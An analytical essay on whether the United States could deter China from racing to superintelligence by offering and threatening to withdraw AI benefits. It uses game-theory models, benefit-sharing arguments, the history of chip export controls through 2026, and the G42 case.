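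The argument fails if winning alone is worth more than mutual restraint. If the 2 in the table were a 12, a state would do better to race no matter what its rival did, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman rule this out by assuming, without argument, that states seek security more than expansion. A government that hopes for dominance and is confident of controlling its AI may not put security first. An autocrat might also welcome the concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman list as a danger.

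Deterrence also fails if neither side can count on the other to stop. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. If it does not build one, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will, and that the result will be just as bad. The United States therefore builds, even though it risks human extinction. It would do better to abstain if it could reduce the chance of China building one to below 10 percent, which an agreement with reliable inspections might achieve.

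*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is more pessimistic because, in its model, waiting does not make anyone safer. The paper compares the race to AGI with a nuclear standoff. Let V be the value of a successful nuclear first strike, π the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it does not and I the cost of the attempt. A state is indifferent between striking and waiting when

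V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

A larger D makes a strike less attractive, because a state that waits avoids the damage. If the cost of the attempt is negligible and the strike has an even chance of success, the state would attack only if V were at least as large as D. In the AI race, however, a state that waits may still suffer a catastrophe caused by a rival. Under the model's assumptions, a rival that succeeds dominates the waiting state completely.

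This result depends on two assumptions that the other works dispute. The first is that the rival will keep racing whatever the state does. Katzke and Futerman agree that racing is the better choice in that case, but they dispute this result over whether both sides could stop together. The second is that the state that loses the race loses almost everything. If its nuclear weapons still protected it, as Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect, losing would be unpleasant but survivable, and waiting would look much safer.

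Inspection is another possible weakness. States often reject arms control because monitoring would reveal too much about their other forces. Katzke and Futerman think this problem would be manageable for superintelligence, since the largest training projects need huge data centres and would be easy to distinguish from most civilian AI. They acknowledge that this may change if developers can spread training across many sites or need much less computing power. The distinction also looks less clear when the most advanced commercial models are themselves steps towards superintelligence, because a company could describe a training run towards superintelligence as work on its next product.

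### What the American and Chinese governments believe

None of this shows which beliefs the two most important governments hold. The evidence on the United States is mixed. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. But a month later, Katzke and Futerman found that such thinking had not yet significantly influenced American military and industrial policy. They wrote that the dominant view in American politics was that the country should keep a general technological advantage over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence.

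The Cairo Review essay describes a much stronger belief in decisive strategic advantage among American officials only about half a year later. Opinion may have changed, but the essay is weak evidence of that, because its author strongly opposes American export controls and does not quote an official expressing the belief. LawAI also writes that many leaders expect AGI to be militarily decisive, but the example it gives is Dario Amodei, who heads an AI company and may influence a government without sharing its views.

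There is even less evidence about what China believes. The Cairo Review essay says that officials in Beijing know about the American idea of a decisive strategic advantage but have probably not thought through its implications. It also says that the Chinese companies building the most advanced models have little or no connection to the military and concentrate on civilian applications. If the government has the same priorities, it may care little about winning a race to superintelligence and a lot about access to chips and models that its industries can use. Threatening to withdraw AI benefits would then be more likely to work, though also less necessary. But a company's products are poor evidence of what its government would do if it thought a rival was about to gain overwhelming power.

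Some Chinese analysts have seen American companies as more of a threat. Patell and Guest quote research by Xiao (2025) on reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that learned to play the board game Go better than any human. Chinese military researchers consistently connected DeepMind's capabilities with American state power. They do not set policy, but their reaction suggests that Beijing might treat a private American breakthrough as a strategic threat.

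Outside observers had not settled the question by 2026. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a general essay on AI strategy, notes that many people are sure China is determined to beat the United States at the frontier, but treats this as disputed. Patell and Guest, writing in February 2026, say only that foreign governments "might be extremely concerned" about powerful AI in American hands, and that the threat may become more prominent as the technology advances.

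They also raise the possibility that a rival expects to catch up. The Cairo Review essay gives some reasons why Beijing might, including China's long-term energy planning and Huawei's efforts to build a domestic supply of advanced chips. The author does not show that Chinese leaders find these reasons convincing. If they do, they may be less afraid of a temporary American lead, but they would not necessarily be easier to deter, because an agreement to halt frontier development could also end their chance of catching up.

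## A guaranteed share against a gamble on everything

Dennis and colleagues suggest that a state behind the frontier might do better to take a promised share of AI's benefits than to race. This could be true even for a government that believes a decisive strategic advantage is possible. If AI makes the world vastly richer, a modest share could buy most of what a state wants. Threatening to stop providing that share could then deter the state far more than threatening to cut off cloud computing or access to a model.

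### Why a share might be enough

The argument depends on diminishing returns, meaning that the more a person or state already has, the less another unit is worth to it. Bostrom observes in *Superintelligence* that people do not usually stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and that states do not usually risk all their territory for a 10 percent chance of having ten times as much. Both bets break even on average, so those who refuse them must care more about keeping what they have than about gaining more.

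With AI, the prize could be so large that diminishing returns matter a great deal. Bostrom notes that the observable universe, if nobody else lives in it, contains more than one galaxy for every person alive. He thinks most people would much rather be sure of one galaxy than have a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. He also expects competitors to be more careful about safety if each has a stake in the others' success. If they think coming second means losing everything, they will take any risk to get ahead.

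In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) compare sharing the benefits of AI to insurance. Nobody is sure who will build superintelligence first, so most actors would gain from a scheme that moved some of the winnings to the losers. The scheme might also cost the winner very little. They imagine a state so rich that it could give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life for 0.1 percent of its GDP.

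But insurance mainly appeals to people who do not yet know whether they will need it. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a later session of Katja Grace's reading group, Bostrom wants collaboration to start early for this reason, although few people recognise the project's importance at that stage. By the time a government takes superintelligence seriously, it may already expect to win.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, developed the argument further in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. In a "Paretotopian" outcome, almost everyone is better off and almost nobody is worse off. Suppose two parties each hold half a unit of resources. If the total grows by 50 percent and one party takes 90 percent of it, the other's holdings fall from 0.5 units to 0.15. If the total grows a thousandfold and one party takes 90 percent, the other still gets 100 units, which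 is 200 times what it had.

Drexler concludes that taking everything is only slightly better than taking a reasonable share. Trying to take everything also provokes conflict, so he thinks a party that accounts for this risk should aim for a division that the others find reasonably fair. Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, commenting online on Leopold Aschenbrenner's work, wished that Aschenbrenner had written more about this and less about competition. Cirstea thinks the potential gains are so large that reaching them safely matters more than exactly how much each side gets.

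### A worked example

Suppose AI raises the total to 1,000 units, where one unit is what the state has today. The bargain would give the state 200. If it races and wins, it takes all 1,000, and if it races and loses, it keeps 1. For simplicity, the example ignores the expense of racing and any risk of catastrophe.

If every unit is worth the same to the state, racing is worth 1,000p + (1 − p) on average, where p is its chance of winning. This is more than 200 if p is above about 20 percent.

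Drexler represents diminishing returns with a logarithm, so each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value. On this scale, 1 unit is worth 0, 200 units are worth about 5.3 and 1,000 units are worth about 6.9. The state should then race only if 6.9p exceeds 5.3, or p is above about 77 percent. A near rival with an even chance of winning would take the guaranteed share.

Winning is worth only 1.3 times as much as the share here, compared with twenty times as much as the benefits in the earlier example, where a 15 percent chance of winning was enough to make a state race. A leader who values resources in the same way and gives up 200 of its 1,000 units under the bargain also loses only about 3 percent of the value it places on all 1,000.

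The threshold is lower if the state doubts it will receive its share. In 1986, for example, Mikhail Gorbachev refused to believe Ronald Reagan's offer to share missile-defence technology. Suppose the leaders see a 40 percent chance that the provider will cheat them and leave them with 1 unit. The bargain is then worth 0.6 × 5.3, or about 3.2, and the threshold falls from 77 to 46 percent. If every unit is worth the same, the threshold falls from 20 to 12 percent.

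The threshold also depends on how much growth the leaders expect. The table shows the chance of winning above which a state should race if the bargain guarantees it a fifth of the total and a losing racer keeps 1 unit.

| Total after AI | Guaranteed share | Threshold with diminishing returns | Threshold if every unit is worth the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 30% | 11% |
| 100 | 20 | 65% | 19% |
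| 1,000 | 200 | 77% | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 88% | 20% |

A government that expects AI to make the world ten times richer would therefore race at much lower odds of winning than one that expects a thousandfold increase. Drexler said in a 2018 talk that policymakers could not seriously discuss growth on this scale. His conclusion in a later article of the same title depends on decision-makers understanding the prospect in advance. A provider might have to convince a near rival's leaders that such growth is likely before it could tempt them with a share.

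On a logarithmic scale, the step from a fifth of the total to all of it is worth about 1.6, however large the total is. Growth raises the threshold because it gives the state more to lose without increasing the value of taking the rest. In a footnote, Drexler acknowledges that the scale is unrealistic because it treats doubling an income of $100,000 as equal to doubling one of $100 million, though most people would care much more about the first. He thinks decision-makers would judge a single enormous change from their current position, so the difference between two vast fortunes would look small to them. If so, the thresholds in the table are too low.

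The thresholds are too high if losing the race is less disastrous than the example assumes. If the technology spread and the loser ended up with 50 units, the threshold would fall from 77 to 46 percent, even if the state fully trusted the provider. The RAND model of the race, in which the second-place state can adopt the winner's technology, is closer to this case. A state that expects to become rich whoever wins has less reason to race, but it would also lose less by breaking the bargain.

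### When relative position matters more

Power, status and safety depend on what a state has compared with its rivals, so greater wealth would not settle disputes over them. Drexler said that fighting over the resources of the South China Sea would look absurd in a future of great abundance, but governments contest those waters partly for military position and national pride. If a state values only its proportion of the total, 200 units out of 1,000 are worth a fifth as much as winning, and the threshold returns to about 20 percent.

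Bostrom and Drexler both accept part of this objection. Bostrom observes that if several people each want to be the richest in the world, no amount of wealth can satisfy them all. Drexler describes the value people place on power over others as a remaining problem. He also warns that the hostility created by competition for resources would persist even if the competition disappeared.

Scholars of international relations have argued about a similar problem since the 1980s. A state makes an absolute gain if a deal leaves it better off than before, and a relative gain if it gains more than its partner. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco defends the realist view that international anarchy, the lack of any government above states, makes them reluctant to cooperate. He argues that the rival liberal institutionalists misunderstand why. Realists think a state may refuse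 a profitable deal because its partner would profit more and could later turn the difference into military power.

Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes on the debate, gives a realist formula for the value of a deal:

value = own payoff − k × (rival's payoff − own payoff)

The number k measures how much the state minds the gap between its wealth and its rival's. Suppose the state gets 200 units, its only rival gets 800, and k is one third. The bargain is worth 200 − 600/3 = 0 to the state. If both states have 1 unit today, the present is worth 1, because there is no gap. The state would rather both stayed poor than become 200 times richer under the bargain, so the provider could not deter it by threatening to take its share away.

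Robert Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argues that states' concern for relative gains depends on the constraints they face and need not come from wanting to be ahead for its own sake. An essay on E-International Relations identifies how much states would lose by fighting as an important constraint. If they would lose little, a partner's larger gain is dangerous and cooperation is unlikely. States can focus more on their own gains when the losses from war would be large enough to prevent conflict.

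A decisive strategic advantage would let its holder fight with very little loss. Bostrom imagines a country so far ahead that it could disarm every other country at the press of a button, without injuring anyone. He expects a first strike to be much more tempting then. Such a country could also take back a weaker state's 200 units at will. If nuclear weapons still made war unbearably destructive, the weaker state could worry much less about the 800 units it did not get.

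The number of rivals also matters. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Duncan Snidal (1991) finds that concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states, but much less when there are more competitors. One likely reason is that a state that refuses a profitable deal with one rival falls behind all the others. A bargain mainly between the United States and China is close to the two-state case, where this concern is a greater obstacle.

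Snidal also finds that relative gains matter much less if the states were not in a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. If Katzke and Futerman are right that both sides would rather stop than win, relative gains may not be a large obstacle. But a model that leaves out relative gains cannot show whether they are one. As *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) notes, simply showing that cooperation benefits states in the long run does not answer the realist objection. The 77 percent threshold does not answer it either, because it counts only the state's own resources.

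In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which it would give up its nuclear monopoly and an international agency would control nuclear technology and uranium mining. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would lose their vetoes on nuclear matters. According to Bostrom, Stalin rejected the plan because he saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies. A larger share of the benefits of nuclear energy would not have removed that objection.

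### Three rulers

Three hypothetical rulers are each offered 200 units out of 1,000. The first wants wealth, for himself or for his country. He is the ruler Bostrom and Drexler have in mind, and he should accept unless he is very confident of winning the race. Even if he sees a 40 percent chance that the provider will cheat him, he would not race for a one-in-three chance of winning.

His appetite may be harder to satisfy after AI transforms the economy, because wealth could buy new things. Bostrom suggests that a digital mind with a thousand times more computing power could enjoy a subjective life a thousand times longer. But he thinks most people would choose 2,000 extra years of life for certain over a one-in-ten chance of 30,000, even though the gamble averages 3,000 years. Bostrom points out that a utilitarian, by contrast, would value a billion galaxies a billion times as much as one,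 because they could hold a billion times as many happy lives. A ruler who wanted to spread a religion or ideology as widely as possible might reason the same way, and his threshold would then be close to 20 percent.

If the second ruler wants only primacy, the offer is worthless to him, since 200 units would leave him behind whoever held the other 800. In the example, where racing costs nothing, he races however small his chance of winning. A larger offer would not help unless it made his share larger than anyone else's, which the provider is unlikely to accept. Few rulers care only about primacy. If wealth and primacy each made up half the value of winning for him, the share would give him 77 percent of the wealth half and none of the primacy half. He would then race only if his chance of winning were above about 38 percent, which might still be enough to restrain a state well behind the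 leader.

The third ruler wants to be left alone. Bostrom and colleagues argue that power, like wealth, has diminishing returns for most people, who would much rather be certain of controlling their own lives than have a 10 percent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 percent chance of controlling none. A ruler with the same preference has no use for most of what he would win, so he might accept far fewer than 200 units.

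He needs to know whether he would be safe after accepting the bargain. If winning would also make him safe and losing would not, he should race only if his chance of winning is higher than his chance of being safe under the bargain. If he sees an 80 percent chance that the bargain would keep him safe, he abstains at almost any realistic odds of winning, but if he sees only a 10 percent chance, he races at odds the first ruler would reject.

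Drexler claims that defences can be stable even when resources are very unequal, but his article does not give the detailed case for this. If he is right, the third ruler could spend part of his share on such defences and be easy to deter. Otherwise, raising his share from 200 units to 300 would do little for him, because the provider would still have 700 to use against him.

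## What can be withdrawn and how much it would be missed

A provider could cut off model access, computing power and money today. A recipient would miss each only to the extent that it could not replace it. Nobody can threaten to stop paying a share of a thousandfold richer world, because that wealth does not exist yet.

Suppose a state values access to a foreign AI model at 10 and the best alternative at 8. If it lost access, it would lose 2, not counting the trouble of switching, so B in the inequality is 2. In the earlier worked example, cutting B from 10 to 2 would narrow the band in which the threat changes the leaders' decision, from almost four percentage points to less than one.

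The benefits also differ in what the recipient keeps and how soon it feels the loss.

| Benefit | What stops | What the recipient keeps | When it feels the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access through an API | Answers to new requests | Finished work, staff skills, any open weights it has downloaded | At once, until it switches to another model |
| Rented computing power | New and running jobs | Models and data it has copied elsewhere | At once |
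| Chips | New deliveries | Chips already delivered | Over several years, as the chips age |
| Cash transfers | Future payments | Money already paid and whatever it bought | On the next payment date |

### Model access

OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024. Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies quickly offered OpenAI's customers there free credits or help moving to their own models. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by Chinese firms from using its services, wherever they operated.

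Neither measure left China without capable models. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on a study by the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, puts the best Chinese models about 6.5 months behind the best American ones. Many of them are open-weight, so a government that loses API access can download one. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) rates DeepSeek's V4, a Chinese model, as behind the frontier but better than any American open-weight model. The best open-weight models therefore trail the frontier by roughly as much as the best Chinese models do.

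A ministry that uses AI to translate documents or draft letters would hardly notice if its model were half a year behind the best. *United States vs China* (Heffernan 2026), a comparison written for investors, reports that in March 2026 the leading Chinese model trailed the leading American one by only about 2.7 percent on Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences. The gap is wider in some specialised fields. Heffernan also reports that a joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, significantly weaker than the latest American models in cyber capabilities.

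A six-month lag would also matter more if AI were improving much faster. If half a year separated a useful assistant from a system that could run a research laboratory, losing access to the newest model would be a serious loss, at least for a state without such a system of its own.

Chinese developers may owe part of their position to distillation, in which they train their own models on the outputs of stronger American ones. According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress estimates that America's roughly sixteenfold advantage in training compute would by itself give it a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation removes about half of that lead. The Chinese government rejects American accusations of malicious distillation.

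If the estimate is right, a provider that actually ended Chinese access to American models would roughly double the lag. But it can hardly threaten to do this, because OpenAI and Anthropic already forbid the access and are presumably trying to stop it. If the provider instead gave Beijing legitimate access as part of a bargain, distillation would become easier, and Chinese developers would keep what their models had already learned even if the provider later cut them off.

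A downloaded model is also useless without chips to run it on. Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* reports that Moonshot paused new subscriptions when demand for Kimi K3 approached the limit of the company's servers. A state may find computing power much harder to replace than a foreign model, even if it can replace the model easily.

### Computing power

Analysts usually measure a country's AI computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same peak performance. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two estimates for China, one based on adding up chips from every source and the other on the computing power needed to train and run Chinese models. Both came to about 2.8 million, although ChinaTalk is confident of the figure only to within an order of magnitude. The Institute for Progress study estimates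 a total of 4.6 million in 2026.

China's share of the world total is even harder to estimate. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* cites an estimate that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips sold from 2022 through 2025 amounted to about 20 million H100-equivalents. China would have between 14 and 23 percent of that total. Its true share in late 2026 is probably lower, because American companies sold many more chips during the year.

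A provider could take away only part of this. The Institute for Progress expected China's total to reach 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, with about 65 percent of it on American-designed chips. Chinese companies would rent 2.8 million of the total from data centres abroad. If all the rented chips are American designs, the total splits into rough thirds:

- 2.8 million rented abroad, which a provider could cut off at once.
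- 2.9 million on American-designed chips inside China, which would keep working but gradually fall behind.
- 3.1 million on other chips, mostly Chinese, which a provider could affect only through their components and the machines that make them.

Chinese factories could not soon replace the American chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to the processor. That estimate includes chips made with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2030, but Huawei's chips would still be three to four years behind.

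The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar result from assumptions that favour Huawei. Even if the company made two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, its computing power would fall from 4 percent to 2 percent of Nvidia's, because Nvidia's output is growing faster.

Market share figures can make China look much more self-sufficient than it is, because a country can buy most of its chips at home and still have far less computing power than it wants. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese chips would take nearly 90 percent of sales in China in 2026. *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026) reports that another research firm, IDC, counted shipments in the first half of the year and found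 that Nvidia still had 34 percent of the market and Huawei 28 percent. The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile, and neither measures computing power.

### Cash

Money is the benefit a near rival could replace most easily. Goldman Sachs projected that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance would spend about $102 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, Heffernan reports. A transfer of $10 billion a year would equal about a tenth of that, and Beijing could borrow that much if the payments stopped. In a poor country, the same transfer might pay for most public services, so its rulers would have much more to fear from losing it.

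A recipient can also prepare for the loss. If it spends half of each payment and saves the rest, it can maintain that spending after a cut-off for as long as it had been receiving payments. A government planning a breakout would have good reason to save.

### Whether a state can keep up without new chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that complied with common safeguards on frontier AI. Belfield argues that this would give the members lasting leverage because such chips are hard to stockpile. They go out of date within years or even months, so a state that can no longer buy new ones cannot compete at the frontier.

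His own figures show why a stockpile might not last. He expects the largest training runs to grow 10,000-fold between GPT-4's release in 2023 and 2030, or nearly fourfold a year. If a state had just enough chips for a frontier training run on the day of the cut-off, a year later it would have about a quarter of what it needed, and after two years about a fourteenth.

In practice the decline might be slower. Developers have kept using earlier generations of chips for frontier training for roughly four years, according to the Institute for Progress. A racing state could also move chips from its banks, shops and hospitals to a single training run. The public would then bear most of the loss at first, while the forbidden project continued.

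Chinese models are only about half a year behind despite the huge American advantage in training compute, but this is weaker evidence against Belfield than it seems, because China has never been fully cut off from Western hardware. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* examined 130 language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained more than 90 percent of them on Western hardware. Since then, Chinese companies have bought weaker American chips legally, rented better ones abroad and apparently smuggled others.

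DeepSeek V4 could be an important counterexample because DeepSeek reportedly trained it on Huawei chips, but the evidence is unclear. *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes how DeepSeek adapted the model for Huawei's chips, but mostly discusses running it, which is easier than training it. *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* (The Indian Express) describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models. These patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed China to buy.

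Belfield acknowledges that export controls encourage smuggling, domestic chipmaking and methods that need less computing power. In 2024 he thought smuggling was fairly insignificant and Chinese self-sufficiency was years if not decades away. His view of domestic chipmaking still looks sound, but smuggling now looks like a larger problem than he thought, since American prosecutors in 2026 charged three people with conspiring to send China billions of dollars' worth of servers containing advanced Nvidia chips.

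Belfield is therefore probably right about a complete cut-off that lasts several years, but nobody has yet imposed one. The partial cut-off has delayed China by months. Even a complete cut-off might take effect too late if the race is short.

If losing its chip supply also reduced a state's chance of winning, the threat of that loss would deter in a way that the threat of losing model access or money would not. In the earlier worked example, leaders who saw a 20 percent chance of winning expected to gain 19 by racing and to lose benefits worth 8, so they raced. Suppose losing the chip supply would lower their chance to 12 percent. Allowing for the one-in-five chance that the provider does not respond, they would expect to gain only about 5, which is less than the 8 they would lose, so they would abstain. Most of the change comes from deterrence by denial, because the lower chance of winning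 removes about 14 of the 19 they had expected to gain. But the threat to the benefits is still needed, because leaders who put no value on them would race for the remaining 5.

### China since 2022

The United States began restricting exports of Nvidia's best chips to China in August 2022 and issued much broader controls that October. After Washington tightened the controls in October 2023, Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with them. The Trump administration stopped H20 exports in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Chinese officials then urged companies not to buy the chip.

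In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which the Institute for Progress describes as almost six times as powerful as the H20. The institute expected Huawei to have no equivalent until the end of 2027 at the earliest. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and chips passing through the country on their way to China faced a 25 percent tariff.

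This time Beijing held up the trade. By May 2026 Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The companies had held off buying after guidance from their government. In July Chinese officials reportedly told some of them that they could buy limited numbers for training models, and the total approved may be below 200,000 chips.

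By November about 600,000 H200s had piled up in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter mainland China, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The H200 has the same peak processing speed as the H100, so these chips equaled about 13 percent of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents China already had.

Chinese companies wanted the chips. In the unofficial market, the price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000). But the threat of withdrawal has to deter the government, which was more worried about depending on American technology. It also wanted to support domestic chipmakers, and reportedly feared that someone might tamper with the chips while they passed through the United States. The government left 600,000 advanced chips in storage, so it seems unlikely to abandon a race in order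 to keep receiving more.

A full cut-off might matter more to Beijing than the refusal suggests, because Chinese companies had other sources of computing power while the H200s sat in Hong Kong. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card, CNA reports. Chinese companies could also rent better chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that American rules from 2023 barred exports to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not expressly mention renting out the computing power. Data centres in South-East Asia grew quickly to meet the demand. In Johor, Malaysia, Chinese technology companies lease about 65 percent of data-centre capacity, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026).

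In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the export controls, issued a rule on remote access to try to close this route. BIS says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). It took effect on November 19 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

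Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will give a Chinese company access to more computing power than roughly 760 H100s provide. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that the rule can also cover chips already installed abroad. An owner that later starts renting that much computing power to a Chinese company needs new permission. The president of Tencent said that the rule "sets everyone back in China".

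The rule weakens the distinction between delivered and continuing benefits. American regulators can't reach a chip in Shanghai, but they may be able to reach one in Malaysia, because its owner usually wants to keep buying from American companies. Nvidia has also said it will require some foreign data centres to use a tool that checks where their chips are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Both measures make it easier to notice when chips have moved or changed hands, but neither lets the provider switch off a chip remotely.

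On November 17 Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping H200s and similar chips to China. The H200 was already two generations behind Nvidia's best chip. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips in China in the previous quarter, about 2 percent of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

None of these restrictions was a threat of the kind the proposals describe, because Washington never offered to keep supplying chips if China limited its AI. The episode gives some evidence of how much China's rulers value American chips, but not of whether they would accept limits in exchange for them. It has also made the threat much weaker, because a provider would have to start selling China advanced chips again, and persuade Beijing to let them in, before it could threaten to cut them off.

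American officials apparently hoped that selling H200s would slow China's efforts to make its own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. If they were right, the United States could preserve its leverage by keeping China dependent on American chips. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* expected the sales to make little difference to those efforts, because Huawei could not meet domestic demand anyway and Beijing would protect the market for Chinese chips by telling companies to buy them.

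Events in 2026 fit the second view better. Chinese officials wanted companies to run models on domestic chips and reserve the H200s for training, and Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its main AI chips, which looked likely to fall short of demand. Selling China more chips would probably not have stopped it from building a substitute. But the substitute is improving slowly, so a complete cut-off could still do serious damage for several years.

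### What G42 gave up

The United Arab Emirates is a more encouraging example for a provider. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi with close ties to the ruling family, used equipment from Huawei and owned shares in Chinese technology companies, including ByteDance. American officials worried that it might pass advanced technology to China. In December 2023 G42's chief executive said the company would phase out Chinese hardware, and by early 2024 it had sold its Chinese investments. That April Microsoft announced it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, which agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud.

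G42 made a real concession for American chips and money. It had little choice if it wanted to build large data centres, because Huawei could not make enough chips even for China. The American offer was therefore much better than the best substitute, and B was large.

But G42 gave up only a supplier and some shares, and kept its AI programme. It had released an Arabic language model, Jais, in 2023, and other Emirati institutions went on developing their own models. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced plans for a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 would build. The bargain gave the UAE much more computing power than it would otherwise have had.

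The UAE also had far less to lose by agreeing than a near rival would. Its companies were pursuing frontier capabilities, but it had little chance of beating both the United States and China. Changing suppliers probably improved its position in AI, so the offer did not have to outweigh hope of dominance or fear of defeat.

The United States still has some leverage over the UAE. The November 2026 rule restored licence requirements for advanced chips going to several groups of countries, including the UAE's group. The United States can therefore refuse the next shipment, although the Emirati company G42 would keep the chips it already has. Belfield expected the UAE and Saudi Arabia to resent losing access to advanced chips for lacking effective regulation of frontier AI. A demand that G42 stop training more capable models would probably cause much more resentment, and would be a better test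 of the threat. The terms G42 accepted in 2024 mainly concerned its ties with China and placed no comparable limit on its models' capabilities.

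## Short timelines

The condition for deterrence uses a single value, B, for the benefits a provider could withdraw. But benefits such as model access and yearly payments arrive over time, so a state that is cut off mainly loses future benefits. If its leaders expect someone to win the race soon, they would expect to lose only a few years of benefits.

### Why cooperation needs a future

In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain why the length of a relationship matters. Two players who both cooperate get $3 each, and two who both defect get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But if they play repeatedly, a player who defects in one round may lose the other's cooperation in later rounds. Axelrod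 calls the weight of these later rounds the shadow of the future.

Suppose each player would respond to a single defection by never cooperating again. Cooperating is then at least as profitable as defecting if the chance of another round is at least one half. If the chance is lower, the extra $2 from defecting now is worth more than the future cooperation the player gives up.

Cooperation can collapse if both players know which round will be the last. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both defect. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Axelrod contrasts this with the western front in 1915, where soldiers often refrained from shelling the roads that carried the enemy's rations, because the enemy could do the same to them. The same small units faced each other for long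 periods, and neither side knew when the standoff would end.

Governments do not know when an AI race will end either. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, attaches little importance to the collapse from a known last round, because small changes to the game, such as uncertainty about the final date, can prevent it. But an agreement can still fail if the end is uncertain and probably near. In Fearon's model, a state keeps an agreement if

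rΔ ≤ ln((a + c) / (a − z))

Here r is the rate at which the state discounts the future, and Δ is the time its partner needs to detect and respond to a violation. Each year, the agreement is worth z to the state, cheating while the partner still complies is worth a, and the state loses c if cooperation has broken down.

Suppose a = 2, z = 0.5 and c = 0.5, and a violation goes unanswered for six months. The state then complies if r is below about 1.02 a year. A constant chance that the relationship will end has the same effect as a higher discount rate. Leaders who discount at 5 percent a year and expect the race to last another 20 years on average have an r of about 0.10, so they comply. If they expect it to last only six more months on average, r is about 2.05, so they cheat. They switch from complying to cheating when the expected time left in the race falls below about a year. If their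 partner could respond within one month, they would switch at about two months.

These figures make the agreement look stronger than it is, because they are based on the assumption that the end of the relationship favours neither side. In an AI race, cheating would also raise the cheater's chance of winning.

Fearon finds that states hold out longer for good terms if they expect to live with them for a long time. In one version of his model, the average delay before agreement is about 11 years if states discount the future at 10 percent a year, and about one year if they discount it at 100 percent. Governments that expect the race to end soon might therefore sign quickly. But they have no reason to bargain seriously over an agreement they expect nobody to keep, so a quick signature may mean little.

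### What remains to be lost

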